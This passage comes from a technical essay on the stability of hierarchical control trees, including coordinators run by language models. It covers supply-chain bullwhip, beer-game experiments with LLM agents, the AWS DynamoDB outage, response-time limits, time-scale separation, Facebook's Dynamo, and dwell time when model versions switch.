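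Two coordinators can exceed the limit together even if each would be stable alone. If both respond to the same shortage with a gain of 0.4 and a two-hour delay, their combined gain is 0.8, as in the unstable run above.

One remedy is for the root to act less often. If it orders a correction, waits three hours for the effect to become visible and then measures again, a gain of 0.8 is safe. The shortage falls to 200 tonnes after three hours and to 40 after six, which is faster than hourly corrections can achieve without overshoot. However, if a new shortage begins just after a measurement, the root doesn't detect it for almost three hours.

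### Orders that grow along a supply chain

Delay has a similar effect when goods pass through several companies. A shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory, and the orders often vary more at each stage. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the *bullwhip effect* after they noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate while the orders reaching the company fluctuated strongly.

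Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much of this comes from forecasting and delay alone. In their model, a shop forecasts daily demand by averaging sales over the last *p* days. It keeps enough stock, including goods on order, to cover the *lead time* of *L* days between an order and its arrival. If demand on different days is independent, the variance of the shop's orders is at least

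1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

times the variance of customer demand. The formula follows from what the shop does after one unusual day. With a lead time of two days and a five-day average, sales of ten tonnes above normal raise the average by two tonnes and the target stock by four. The shop orders ten extra tonnes to replace what it sold and four to reach the new target. When that day drops out of the average, the shop orders four tonnes less than normal. Each deviation in demand therefore produces one order deviation 1.4 times as large and a later one 0.4 times as large, and 1.4² + 0.4² is 2.12.

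If the wholesaler and distributor apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12 at each stage, or about 9.5 over three stages. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen and colleagues on the same model, shows that if every stage also sees final demand, the formula applies only once, to the sum of the lead times. In this example the lead times add up to six days, which gives a factor of about 6.3. Sharing final demand therefore removes only about a third of the variance here.

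Averaging over 20 days instead of five would reduce the growth over three stages to about 1.8 times, with or without shared demand figures. But the forecast would then take 20 days to fully reflect a lasting change in demand. The tradeoff is the same as between a strong and a weak gain, and Chen and colleagues likewise advise smoother forecasts when lead times are long. They also found the same lower bound when many shops order from one manufacturer, so a larger span does not remove the effect.

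In a supply chain, an order is both a report of demand and a request for goods, so a wholesaler who sees only orders cannot tell how much of an increase came from customers. In a reporting tree, a leaf controller can report its plant's sales separately from its request for stock, and the coordinators can pass the sales figures up unchanged. The coordinators also hold no stock, and goods do not have to travel through them. But if each plant reports only what it needs, including a safety margin, and each region adds its own margin, the tree behaves like a supply chain.

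### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom simulation of such a chain. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides every week how much to order. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players pay for unsold stock and unmet orders.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the players with DeepSeek and GPT models and repeated each set-up 32 times. The models were given the range of customer demand and told that it would not change over time, but order variance still increased along the chain by 74–82%. Like human players in earlier experiments, the models gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered but not received. The root makes the same mistake at hours 3 and 4 in the unstable run.

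Replacing a single wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a stronger reasoning model lowered that agent's costs but raised the whole chain's costs. Letting all four agents see each other's stock and unmet orders helped much more, and reduced average order variance by 31–56% in teams where every agent used the same model.

Another experiment suggests that extra information can make agents perform worse. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) lowered costs by 7–38% by giving agents the current customer demand. Adding past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped a weaker model further, but made the more advanced models do worse than with current demand alone. Figures on stock and goods in transit often strengthened the bullwhip effect, which seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result.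 The experiments used different models and prompts, so a plant owner would have to test each added figure with the model that will use it.

The agents in this experiment kept average costs low but were unreliable. In 25-week games, teams using the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than teams of students, and teams using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower. But across 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 and once reached 8,644. Even when customers bought four units every week, Qwen's orders differed between games. The differences were small for the retailer, larger for the stages above it, and tended to grow during the game. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". An unusual order early in the game changes the stock and deliveries that later decisions depend on, so randomness in one decision can affect the game for weeks.

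Voting, in which each agent took the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts, did not stop orders from varying widely between games. The attempts shared the same faults, such as overreacting to shortages and ignoring goods in transit. A limit on each agent's spending prevented panic orders and cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen. Training Qwen on simulated supply chains worked better, reducing its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its highest from 2,847 to 1,353. The model had not simply memorised the test, because it trained on random demand rather than the standard beer-game pattern used in the test, but both used the same simulated chain.

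### Counting corrections that are already on their way

The root can avoid the mistake about goods in transit by keeping a list of its own recent directives. At hour 3 of the unstable run, its report shows a shortage of 1,000 tonnes, but the list shows 800 tonnes already ordered that the report does not yet include. The root subtracts these to estimate a present shortage of 200 tonnes, and orders 160. The actual shortage then falls from 1,000 tonnes to 200, 40 and 8, as it would without a delay, but starting two hours later.

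This kind of prediction depends on the plants responding as the root assumes. If they make only half of what it orders, the shortfall at hour 5 is about 500 tonnes instead of eight. The root also can't account for an unreported breakdown. It therefore has to compare each prediction with the later report and revise its assumptions when the two differ.

*Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction* (2025) applies a similar idea to a language model's own response time. The system predicts the next input and corrects for wrong predictions. This saves time when the next observation is largely predictable, as a plant's stock usually is from one hour to the next, but it helps least during a sudden breakdown, when a fast response is most important.

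### An outdated plan at Amazon

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outdated plan disrupted many of the services of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. It affected the address records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the DNS Planner regularly decides which servers should handle requests to each DynamoDB address. Three other programs, the DNS Enactors, work independently of one another to put these plans into effect. In the terms used here, the Planner is a coordinator and its plans are directives. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the failure developed in its Northern Virginia region:

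1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked once that it was newer than the plan in force, and began updating the addresses. It had to retry several of them and fell unusually far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check no longer meant anything, because a newer plan had come into force since.
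4. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
5. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the regional address lost all its servers. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The engineers had identified the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but further delays kept the disruption going until 2:20 p.m. Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers has to check every physical machine every few minutes to renew its *lease*, a permission that otherwise expires. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the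 queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and it had all its leases back by 5:28 a.m.

Late network settings then caused another failure. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their settings had arrived, marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers stopped these automatic removals at 9:36 a.m.

### Time stamps and expiry dates

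The Enactors had a rule against outdated plans, but they applied it too early. A safer rule is to check the plan's number when making each change, with the check and the change in a single step so that no newer plan can be applied in between. In the plant network, each directive would have a number, and a leaf controller would reject any directive numbered lower than the last one it carried out.

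Ignoring outdated directives works best if directives give totals rather than changes. If "make 60 tonnes today" arrives after a newer directive for 55, the plant can safely ignore it. If the directives are "make ten tonnes more" and "make five tonnes less", the plant needs both, and ignoring the late one leaves its output wrong.

Time stamps on reports also let a coordinator see how old its figures are and use a weaker gain when they arrive late. One time stamp per task may not be enough. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added about 15 seconds to single steps in five systems of language-model agents. Delaying a software tool raised the recorded time by a median of 15.0 seconds, but delaying a handover between agents had effects ranging from a 3-second decrease to a 26-second increase, because the record also included the second agent's work, which varied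 in length. Recording separate times for sending, receiving, starting and finishing would make a delayed handover much easier to find.

An expiry date stops a plant from following an outdated directive when no newer one has replaced it. It could also have stopped the slow Enactor, if the old plan had expired before the program reached the main address. But many permissions expiring during the same outage can cause problems, as happened with the leases at Amazon. An owner could give plants slightly different expiry times and limit how many renewals a coordinator handles at once. A directive also has to stay valid for longer than the usual delay, since one that is valid for an hour is useless if it takes two hours to arrive. Expiry dates don't settle what a plant should do once its last directive has expired, a question that also arises when messages never arrive.

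### How quickly language models respond

Models that reason at length before answering often make better decisions but take longer. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response when tested on games. It beat a faster decision model in five of six types of game when the games paused while the models were thinking. Those scores don't measure how well it would play if the games kept running.

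Other measurements range from a fraction of a second to almost half a minute:

- *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compares models in a shooting game. A tiny model trained for the game took 0.029 seconds per decision, two fast language models took 0.62 and 1.1 seconds, and two reasoning models took 12 and 27 seconds.
- In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), language models commanding drones took between 0.65 and 3.05 seconds for a typical decision.
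- *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a small language model took 1.7–2.5 seconds to give a flight command, while a version specially trained for the task took 0.095–0.144 seconds.

The slowest of these times would hardly matter in the national loop of the plant network. Three 19-second responses in a row, from a region, the root and the region again, take about a minute of the 120. But a badly designed coordinator that made a separate 19-second call for each of its 100 plants, one after another, would need about 32 minutes.

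In faster systems, the same response times rule out direct control. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) reports that some control loops in mobile networks have to act within 10 milliseconds to one second, while large language models typically take 200 milliseconds to several seconds. Running many calls in parallel doesn't solve the problem, because each answer still arrives late. If a loop makes a correction every tenth of a second and each answer takes one second, every correction is ten steps late and the gain has to stay below 0.15. With answers that take 19 seconds, the gain has to stay below 0.01, and the loop would correct almost nothing. A general language model with these response times is therefore too slow to keep a drone level, make an emergency stop or hold the frequency of a power grid.

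### Local authority over fast decisions

The usual remedy is to have a fast local controller make the urgent decisions while the language model sets its goals. In the drone system, the model chooses what the drone should do, and onboard software keeps it stable. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) uses a similar design for driving. Its language model gives only coarse directives, such as whether to keep left or right and which driving style to use, and faster software works out the path. If a directive arrives late, the vehicle may briefly follow an outdated plan, but the faster software can keep controlling it.

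A slow model can also improve the fast controller between tasks. In *The World Won't Wait*, a fast student model plays the game, and a slow teacher studies its failures between attempts. In a related approach, *Program Distillation* (2026) turns a language model's skill into an ordinary program that runs without calling the model. The paper's claim that speed and quality need not conflict applies only to situations the program can handle. In unfamiliar ones, a person or a slower model still has to notice that the program is unsuitable and change it.

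In the plant network, a leaf controller could stop a contaminated line at once and correct its own stock every hour, while the region moved goods between plants and the root planned for the week. A plant can then respond to a fault within minutes even if the root is two hours behind. But leaf controllers can't observe shortages elsewhere, so if one customer needs ten extra tonnes, 100 of them might each make that amount. The owner has to specify which deviations each level may correct, because otherwise the corrections add up and can exceed the stability limit.

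## Stability: what hierarchical control theory proves and assumes

A tree can be unstable even if every controller in it is stable when tested alone. Suppose two regions of the plant network each eliminate half of their own shortage every day. Customers who can't get the good in one region also order it in the other without cancelling their first order, so each tonne of shortage in one region adds 0.6 tonnes to the other region's shortage the next day. If the first region starts 100 tonnes short and the second starts in balance, the two shortages are 50 and 60 tonnes after one day, and 61 and 60 after two. The total grows by 10% a day, to 110 tonnes and then 121. An engineer who tested the first region while the second was kept in balance would see the shortage shrink from 100 tonnes to 50 and then 25.

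Control theorists usually prove that a whole system is stable by assuming that its levels run at very different speeds or that its parts are weakly coupled. Several premises of these proofs are hard to meet with learned controllers.

### Time-scale separation

Time-scale separation means that each level acts much more slowly than the level below, which settles before the next directive arrives. A simple example shows how much slower the upper level has to be. Suppose the root wants national output *y* to match demand *D*. While output is too low, the root keeps raising its directive *u*, at a speed of *K* times the shortfall. Engineers call such a controller an *integrator*, because its directive is the running total of its corrections. The regions gradually move their own targets *v* towards the directive, and the plants gradually move output towards the regional targets. Each of these two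 levels *lags* by a time τ, which means that it closes about 63% of a fixed gap in that time. In symbols:

- Root: d*u*/d*t* = *K*(*D* − *y*)
- Regions: τ d*v*/d*t* = *u* − *v*
- Plants: τ d*y*/d*t* = *v* − *y*

Deviations from balance behave like *e*^(*st*), where *s* is any solution of

τ²*s*³ + 2τ*s*² + *s* + *K* = 0

They die out if every solution has a negative real part. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, a cubic equation with positive coefficients meets this condition exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 2τ > τ²*K*, or *K*τ < 2. If τ is one hour, the root's gain has to stay below 2 per hour.

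| Gain *K* per hour | Response to a sudden shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Output rises to meet demand without overshooting |
| 1 | Output swings around demand, and each full swing is about a third as large as the one before |
| 2 | The swings neither grow nor shrink |
| 3 | Each full swing is about 60% larger than the one before |

At the stability limit, a full swing takes about 6.3 hours. Each of the two lags delays the correction by an eighth of a swing and the integrator delays it by a quarter, so the correction arrives half a swing late and pushes output further from demand. The cause is the same as with a pure delay, although here every level starts to respond immediately.

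The root's time scale is 1/*K*. Stability only requires this to be longer than half of τ, but a response without overshoot requires it to be at least 6.75 times τ. This is one reason engineers like each level to be several times slower than the one below. Extra levels make the stability limit stricter. With only one lagging level, this model has no limit. With three, *K*τ has to stay below 0.89, and with four, below 0.57.

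*Singular perturbation theory* extends the idea to systems too complicated for such a calculation. It divides the variables into slow ones, *x*, and fast ones, *ξ*, which follow

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *ξ*) and ε d*ξ*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *ξ*)

A small ε makes the fast variables very fast. A typical theorem has three premises:

1. If the slow variables stood still, the fast ones would settle exponentially at an equilibrium, at a rate that has a minimum valid for every position of the slow variables.
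2. The slow variables are stable if the fast ones are always at that equilibrium.
3. The functions *f* and *g* are smooth enough that a small change in a variable causes at most a proportionally small change in the response.

The theorem guarantees that the whole system is stable for every ε below some threshold, but the engineer still has to find that threshold. In the example, a fixed directive would bring both *v* and *y* to *u*. Substituting this into the root's equation gives d*u*/d*t* = *K*(*D* − *u*), which is stable for any positive gain. An engineer who used only this simplified model would approve a gain of 3, although the real network would swing more and more widely. For this network, the cubic equation gives the exact condition for stability, τ < 2/*K*. In larger systems, engineers usually have to settle for a cautious estimate of the threshold.

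The second premise is easy to overlook. In *A Theoretical Framework for Virtual Power Plant Integration*, Peivandizadeh (2025) claims that a control system with several layers is stable if each layer is stable by itself, each is at least ten times slower than the one below, and neighbouring layers' targets agree within a tolerance. The first two conditions do not guarantee stability. Suppose a slow deviation would die out at a rate of 1 per day by itself, and a layer ten times as fast responds to each tonne of it with a deviation of two tonnes. If each of those two tonnes adds one tonne per day to the slow deviation, the slow deviation grows at a rate of about −1 + 2 = 1 per day. Making the fast layer a thousand times faster would not help, because it would still settle at two tonnes for each tonne of slow deviation. The condition on targets does not clearly exclude this case, since both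 layers can have the same target of zero deviation.

*Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) applies premises of this kind to a controller that lacks time to finish its calculations. The controller improves its plan for a limited number of rounds, acts, and continues improving the plan at the next step. Its model also omits the fast part of the machine. The paper proves that the machine converges exponentially to its target if the controller acts often enough. The test case is a simulated two-part robot arm, where the fast variable is the motor's electric current. At a fixed speed and voltage, the current settles at a single value, as the first premise requires. A coordinator that acts on unfinished calculations therefore need not make the system unstable, provided each unfinished answer builds on the last in a known way.

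### Waiting for the level below

Designers often apply time-scale separation as a *multi-rate rule*, which requires the lower loop to settle within one step of the upper loop. *Stable Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Using an Inner Loop Reference Model* (Vermillion, Menezes and Kolmanovsky, 2013) found that many earlier stability guarantees relied on this rule. In the plant network with two lags of an hour each, output completes 95% of a change after 4.7 hours and 99% after 6.6. If the root sends a directive every seven hours, it can order the whole missing amount at once, and less than 1% of the shortfall will remain at the next reading. However, as in a loop with a delay, acting less often makes the root respond later to new shortages.

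Acting rarely can also make a system impossible to control. *A Dual-level Model Predictive Control Scheme for Multi-timescale Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a deviation changes sign at every step unless the controller intervenes. In a plant, this could be a stock that is ten tonnes over target one day and ten under the next. A controller that acts daily can remove the deviation in one day. Suppose it instead chooses a correction every second day and applies it on both days. A correction of five tonnes takes the deviation from 10 to −5 on the first day and back to 10 on the second. Any other constant correction also cancels itself out over the two days. A coordinator that measures the stock only every second day would also see a steady deviation of ten tonnes and could not detect the daily swing.

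Zhang and colleagues add that almost all guarantees of this kind assume the system already has clearly separate fast and slow parts. Their method creates the separation by using two controllers with the same full model, and they tested it in simulation on a boiler and turbine whose parts affect each other strongly. This removes that assumption, but both controllers then need a model of the whole system, which a coordinator of 100 plants is supposed to avoid.

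### A working example: power limits in Facebook's data centres

Facebook's data centres have used a tree of controllers with published cycle times, called Dynamo, to prevent electrical overloads. The equipment on each level of the power supply can deliver less than the equipment below it may demand. For example, a main switchboard rated at 2.5 megawatts may feed four smaller ones that can draw 5 megawatts together. If too many servers are busy at once, a circuit breaker can cut off the power. According to *Dynamo* (2016), by Wu, Deng and colleagues, the system works as follows:

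1. A small program on each server measures its power use and can impose a limit on it. A new limit takes about two seconds to take effect and stabilise.
2. A leaf controller, typically responsible for a few hundred servers, collects their measurements every three seconds, so that it does not read them in the middle of a change.
3. The controllers above collect readings from the controllers below them every nine seconds. Wu and colleagues chose this cycle to be longer than the time a leaf controller needs to settle.

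In one published case, a leaf controller brought several hundred web servers back to a safe level within about six seconds. The controller above it ran on a nine-second cycle, which satisfied the multi-rate rule by about three seconds. A correction lasting four leaf cycles, or 12 seconds, would have broken the rule. Wu and colleagues also give the nine-second cycle for upper-level controllers in general. If a controller two levels above the leaves uses it too, that controller is no slower than the ones directly below it.

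The upper levels can't wait longer, because a main switchboard overloaded by about 5% may trip its breaker in as little as two minutes. If each level were three times slower than the one below, the cycles would be 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 seconds, and the fifth level would be too slow. With a factor of ten, the third level would already have a cycle of 300 seconds. Time-scale separation therefore limits the depth of a tree whenever the top level has to respond to emergencies.

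Two other features make conflicts between levels less likely. First, a controller starts limiting power when use exceeds about 99% of the breaker's rating, aims for 95%, and lifts the limits only when use falls below a third, lower threshold. Without the gap between the thresholds, it might switch the limits on and off continually. Second, the upper levels send only maximum values, and each controller applies either its own limit or the one from above, whichever is lower. Suppose a device can supply 300 kilowatts and its two branches are using 190 and 130. Its controller limits the first branch, which has exceeded its planned 150, to 170. The branch's controller applies this limit because it is lower than its own limit of 200.

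Wu and colleagues report that Dynamo had been running for three years and had prevented 18 potential outages in six months. This is good evidence that such a tree works in practice, but it does not prove stability, and it concerns controllers that intervene mainly in emergencies and follow a simple fixed rule.

### Planning for a level that has not settled

Aircraft and cooling systems may not have levels with clearly different speeds. For such cases, Vermillion and colleagues require the lower loop to respond in an agreed way instead of requiring it to settle. The upper controller includes this agreed response, which they call a *reference model*, in its plans.

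For example, a region might commit to closing half of any remaining gap every hour. If the root orders 80 tonnes more, output should rise by 40 tonnes after one hour, 60 after two and 70 after three. As with the list of recent directives described earlier, the root can send another directive after an hour without ordering the same tonnes twice. If output has risen by only 36 tonnes by then, the root counts only the missing four as an error.

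Stability then depends on two ratios. The first, γ₁, measures how strongly the root's directives respond to such errors, and the second, γ₂, measures the size of the errors relative to the directives. Disturbances die out if each loop is stable by itself and γ₁γ₂ < 1. If the region's errors amount to 10% of the directives and the root responds to each error with a change three times as large, the product is 0.3, so each trip around the loop reduces a disturbance to less than a third of its size. If the region follows the reference model exactly, γ₂ is zero, and the condition γ₁γ₂ < 1 holds however strongly the root responds to errors.

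Vermillion and colleagues also limit how much either controller may change its plan from one step to the next, and tighten this limit as the system approaches its target. Without this limit, the lower loop might never catch up with the revisions. A language-model coordinator that writes a new plan every hour could easily break such a limit, even if each plan is good. An owner could have ordinary code compare successive plans and block large changes, but this would slow the response when a large change is necessary.

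### Weak coupling

The condition γ₁γ₂ < 1 is an example of a *small-gain theorem*. A subsystem's gain is the size of its response relative to the disturbance that caused it. In the two-region example at the start of this section, a steady shortage of 100 tonnes in one region adds 60 tonnes a day to the shortage in the other, while half of the other region's existing shortage disappears each day. The second shortage therefore eventually settles at 120 tonnes. The gain is 1.2 in each direction, and the product is 1.44, which exceeds the limit of 1. If each tonne short added only 0.4 tonnes a day to the other region's shortage, the product would be 0.64, and the total shortage would shrink by 10% a day.

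Larger systems need a test for many subsystems at once. Stability proofs often use a *Lyapunov function*, a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling. Such a number is hard to find for a whole network, so the *vector Lyapunov* method uses one for each subsystem and then checks whether the disturbances between subsystems are weak enough for all the numbers to fall to zero.

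Suppose *n* identical regions each have a deviation *x*ᵢ that decays at a rate of 1 per day when the others are in balance. Every other region's deviation affects it with strength *g*:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + *g* × (the sum of the other regions' deviations)

Let *M* be the largest deviation in any region, ignoring whether it is a shortage or a surplus. In that region, recovery reduces the deviation at a rate of *M*. The other *n* − 1 regions have deviations of at most *M*, so together they can increase it at a rate of at most (*n* − 1)*gM*. The largest deviation therefore shrinks at a rate of at least

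(1 − (*n* − 1)*g*) × *M*

This is positive if (*n* − 1)*g* is below 1. For ten regions, *g* has to be below 1/9, or about 0.11.

A network can pass the test and still recover slowly. With *g* at 0.10, ten regions pass, but a shortage that affects them all equally shrinks at a rate of only 0.1 per day. A single region without coupling would halve its shortage in less than 17 hours, but the ten coupled regions would take about seven days, so the good would spoil before the network recovered.

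The limit on *g* depends on how many other regions affect each one. If each region trades with only two neighbours, the test requires 2*g* < 1, however many regions there are. If all 1,000 plants affected one another equally, *g* would have to be below about 0.001. This quantifies Simon's idea of near-decomposability, because a designer can put most of the permitted coupling inside each region and little across the borders.

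The test is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Suppose each region makes extra whenever the others are short, which reverses the sign of the coupling. With a coupling strength of 0.5 and ten regions, the test gives 4.5, so the network fails it. Yet the network is stable, since a shortage common to all regions shrinks at a rate of 5.5 and differences between regions shrink at a rate of 0.5. The test cannot show this because it ignores the sign of the coupling and so treats the regions' help as destabilizing.

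### Links that come and go

Ignoring the sign is useful when links are unreliable. If a road closes or two regions stop trading, the sum of the couplings can only fall, so the calculation for *M* still holds, even if the links change every minute. In the 1970s the engineer Dragoslav Šiljak called this property *connective stability*, meaning that a system stays stable whichever of its links are working.

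A stable network can become unstable when it loses a link. Suppose three regions each recover at a rate of 1 per day. Regions A and B worsen each other's shortages with a strength of 1.5, so they would be unstable by themselves. Region C lends stock to A. A's shortage drains C's stock with a strength of 1.5, and the loan relieves A with the same strength. The loan exactly offsets the harmful coupling, and all deviations eventually die out. If the road between A and C closes, the shortages in A and B grow by about 65% a day. This network fails the test even with the road open, because the couplings that affect A add up to 3.

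In the network of ten identical regions, the test is also exact when only the links' maximum strength is known. The links might all be harmful and at full strength, in which case the network becomes unstable at *g* = 1/9. The test may therefore be the right one for an owner who can't predict how AI controllers in different regions will react to one another, even if it looks too strict at first.

Connective stability covers only links between subsystems that recover by themselves. A region that needs its coordinator's directives to stay stable becomes unstable when it loses the link to that coordinator, and the connective stability test does not cover this case.

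### Hierarchical model predictive control

In *model predictive control*, a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. In the hierarchical version, an upper controller plans with a coarse model, and lower controllers handle the details the model leaves out.

Farina, Zhang and Scattolini (2017), in *A hierarchical MPC scheme for interconnected systems*, show how such a tree can have a guarantee although its upper model is wrong. In the terms of the plant network, their method works like this:

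1. At the start of each week, the root reads a summary of every region's actual state. It plans with a simplified model and sends each region a directive for the week.
2. Each region calculates where the directive alone would take it, using a detailed model, and compares this with the root's prediction.
3. Each region adds daily corrections intended to bring it to the predicted state by the end of the week. It ignores the other regions' corrections when planning these.
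4. Some mismatch remains, partly because of the ignored corrections. The root treats this mismatch as an outside disturbance of limited size and keeps enough capacity in reserve for the largest one possible.

Suppose the root's weekly directives halve any deviation, and the remaining mismatch adds at most 100 tonnes per week. A deviation of 200 tonnes then becomes at most 100 + 100 = 200, and a larger one shrinks. The network eventually stays within about 200 tonnes of its target, so the root has to keep at least that much in reserve. Farina and colleagues prove a similar result for linear systems with many subsystems. They show that the controllers can always find a valid plan and never exceed their limits, and that the deviations shrink to a bounded range around the target.

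The proof has several demanding premises. The coarse model may be wrong about the path, but it must predict the correct final state if a directive stays constant. The lower controllers need enough spare capacity to make up for the difference between the two models. The starting deviation must not be too large. The system must also be stable without control, so that deviations would eventually die out if every controller did nothing. A network in which shortages cause panic buying, which causes further shortages, might not meet this last condition.

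A longer planning interval at the root can reduce the mismatch, because the two models differ less once the fast details have settled. The reserve can then be smaller, but the root responds more slowly. Farina and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation of a building's temperature.

Raghuraman and Koeln's method, in which the upper controller sets how far each subsystem may deviate, guarantees that a system stays within its limits for a fixed period. This holds even if the system has no steady state to return to, as with a vehicle that runs down its battery. The guarantee may be more useful than a proof of stability to a plant owner who only needs to get through a heatwave without overfilling a cold store.

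Schroth, Morton and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems*, that leaving fast behaviour out of the upper loop can reduce performance or safety. They instead use a single controller with a detailed model for the near future and a coarse one for the distant future. In simulations of three robots, it ran up to 16 times faster than planning everything in detail, with no loss of performance. A single robot can give all its data to one controller, but the method doesn't remove the distance, communication overhead and local authority that lead people to build trees for 1,000 plants.

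### Stability without a hierarchy

Research on small electricity networks shows that stable control doesn't always require a hierarchy or layers that run at different speeds. A *microgrid* is a local network that can run separately from the main grid. Its designers usually copy the three layers of large grids. The first quickly balances supply and demand, the second restores the correct frequency, and the third finds the cheapest way to share the load. In *Breaking the Hierarchy*, Dörfler, Simpson-Porco and Bullo (2014) set out to do all three jobs without a central controller or layers that run at different speeds.

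They start with *droop control*, a rule by which each power source lowers its frequency as its output rises. Suppose two sources follow this rule, and for each hertz the frequency drops, one supplies 200 kilowatts more and the other 100. If together they have to supply 90 kilowatts, the frequency falls by 0.3 hertz, and they supply 60 and 30 kilowatts. If the second source's marginal cost rises twice as fast with output, both have the same marginal cost at these outputs, so this is also the cheapest split. The frequency serves the same purpose as the price in the coordination method described earlier, and each source can measure it locally.

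Dörfler and colleagues prove that, in their model, droop control can reach a steady state if and only if that state solves some cost-minimising problem. Choosing the right coefficients in the first layer can therefore do the job of the third.

The second layer corrects the frequency, which is still 0.3 hertz too low. If each source corrected it independently, the frequency would recover, but the sources would no longer share the load as intended. In the method that Dörfler and colleagues prefer, each source also exchanges messages with its neighbours and averages its correction with theirs. According to their analysis, this restores the frequency and keeps the intended shares without a model of the network or a separation of speeds, though some versions still require a suitable choice of gains.

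The result applies to networks that have no closed loops and whose lines all have similar electrical properties, and the analysis treats voltages as constant. Dörfler and colleagues tested the complete design in simulation, and experiments by other researchers support the method for restoring the frequency. Within these limits, the result is a counterexample to the idea that different control tasks must always run at different speeds.

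It is harder to apply to the plant network. In a microgrid, every source can directly measure the total imbalance almost instantly. A plant cannot measure the national shortage, so it would depend on messages passed from neighbour to neighbour, which could take many rounds to cross the country. An owner could publish one national figure for every plant to read, but the figure would need a reliable source and would arrive late.

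### What learned controllers do to the premises

All these results, including the one for microgrids, assume that engineers know how each controller responds. Three of the assumptions behind the results are especially doubtful for learned controllers.

The theorems assume that each controller always stays within a fixed bound, but tests can only show that violations are rare. If a leaf controller stays within its bounds in 1,000 independent tests, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 plants that each make one decision an hour would produce about three violations an hour.

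The response also has to be smooth. A rule with a gain of 0.5 responds almost identically to shortages of 49 and 50 tonnes, but a language model might treat 49 as normal and 50 as an emergency. Suppose it orders nothing for a shortage below 50 tonnes and 200 tonnes otherwise, while the plant loses 20 tonnes an hour. The shortage rises to 60 tonnes, the order turns it into a surplus of 120, and nine hours later the plant is 60 tonnes short again. The deviation stays bounded but never dies out. Dynamo's rule also jumps at its thresholds, but its engineers knew where the jumps were and spaced the thresholds to prevent such cycles.

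A third premise is that the controller doesn't change. A language model's behaviour can change when its developer updates it, when someone edits its instructions, or as messages accumulate in its context. An owner could have the model choose among a few gains that engineers have tested, and let ordinary code calculate the orders. Each gain then has a smooth response and a known bound, but the model can still switch between gains.

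### Retraining, switching and dwell time

Switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. Suppose that under version A of a model, each region makes up half of its shortage every day, but region 1 also lends stock to region 2, so each tonne short in region 2 adds a tonne to region 1's shortage the next day. Version B swaps the two regions' roles.

If region 2 starts 100 tonnes short and version A stays in use, region 1 is 100 tonnes short after one day and again after two, then 75, 50 and 31 over the next three days. Both regions recover. If the owner alternates between A and B every day, region 2 is 125 tonnes short after two days and 181 after four, because each version turns the shortages the other just created into new ones.

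The usual remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, the shortest time a version must stay in use. After *T* days under either version, the larger of the two shortages is at most (1 + 2*T*)/2^*T* times its size at the last switch. This factor is 1.5 after one day, 1.25 after two and 0.875 after three. A dwell time of three days therefore reduces the larger shortage by at least an eighth between switches, but two days would not be enough in this example.

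Retraining the model every month would easily satisfy this rule, but a service that sends each request to whichever model is least busy would not, because the version could change with every decision. The same problem arises if a coordinator changes its approach each time it reads a new report. Testing a new version by itself, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem.

A set of controllers needs no dwell time if the same Lyapunov function decreases under every version, because it then keeps decreasing however the system switches between them. The largest deviation *M* is such a function when every version passes the weak-coupling test described above. An owner could require every update to pass this test, but that would rule out versions A and B, which are both stable.

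### Certificates for learned controllers

A *certificate* of stability is a Lyapunov function with a proof that it falls at every state in a specified range. Researchers can train a neural network to propose the function, but the proof still requires a sufficiently accurate model of the plant and the controller.

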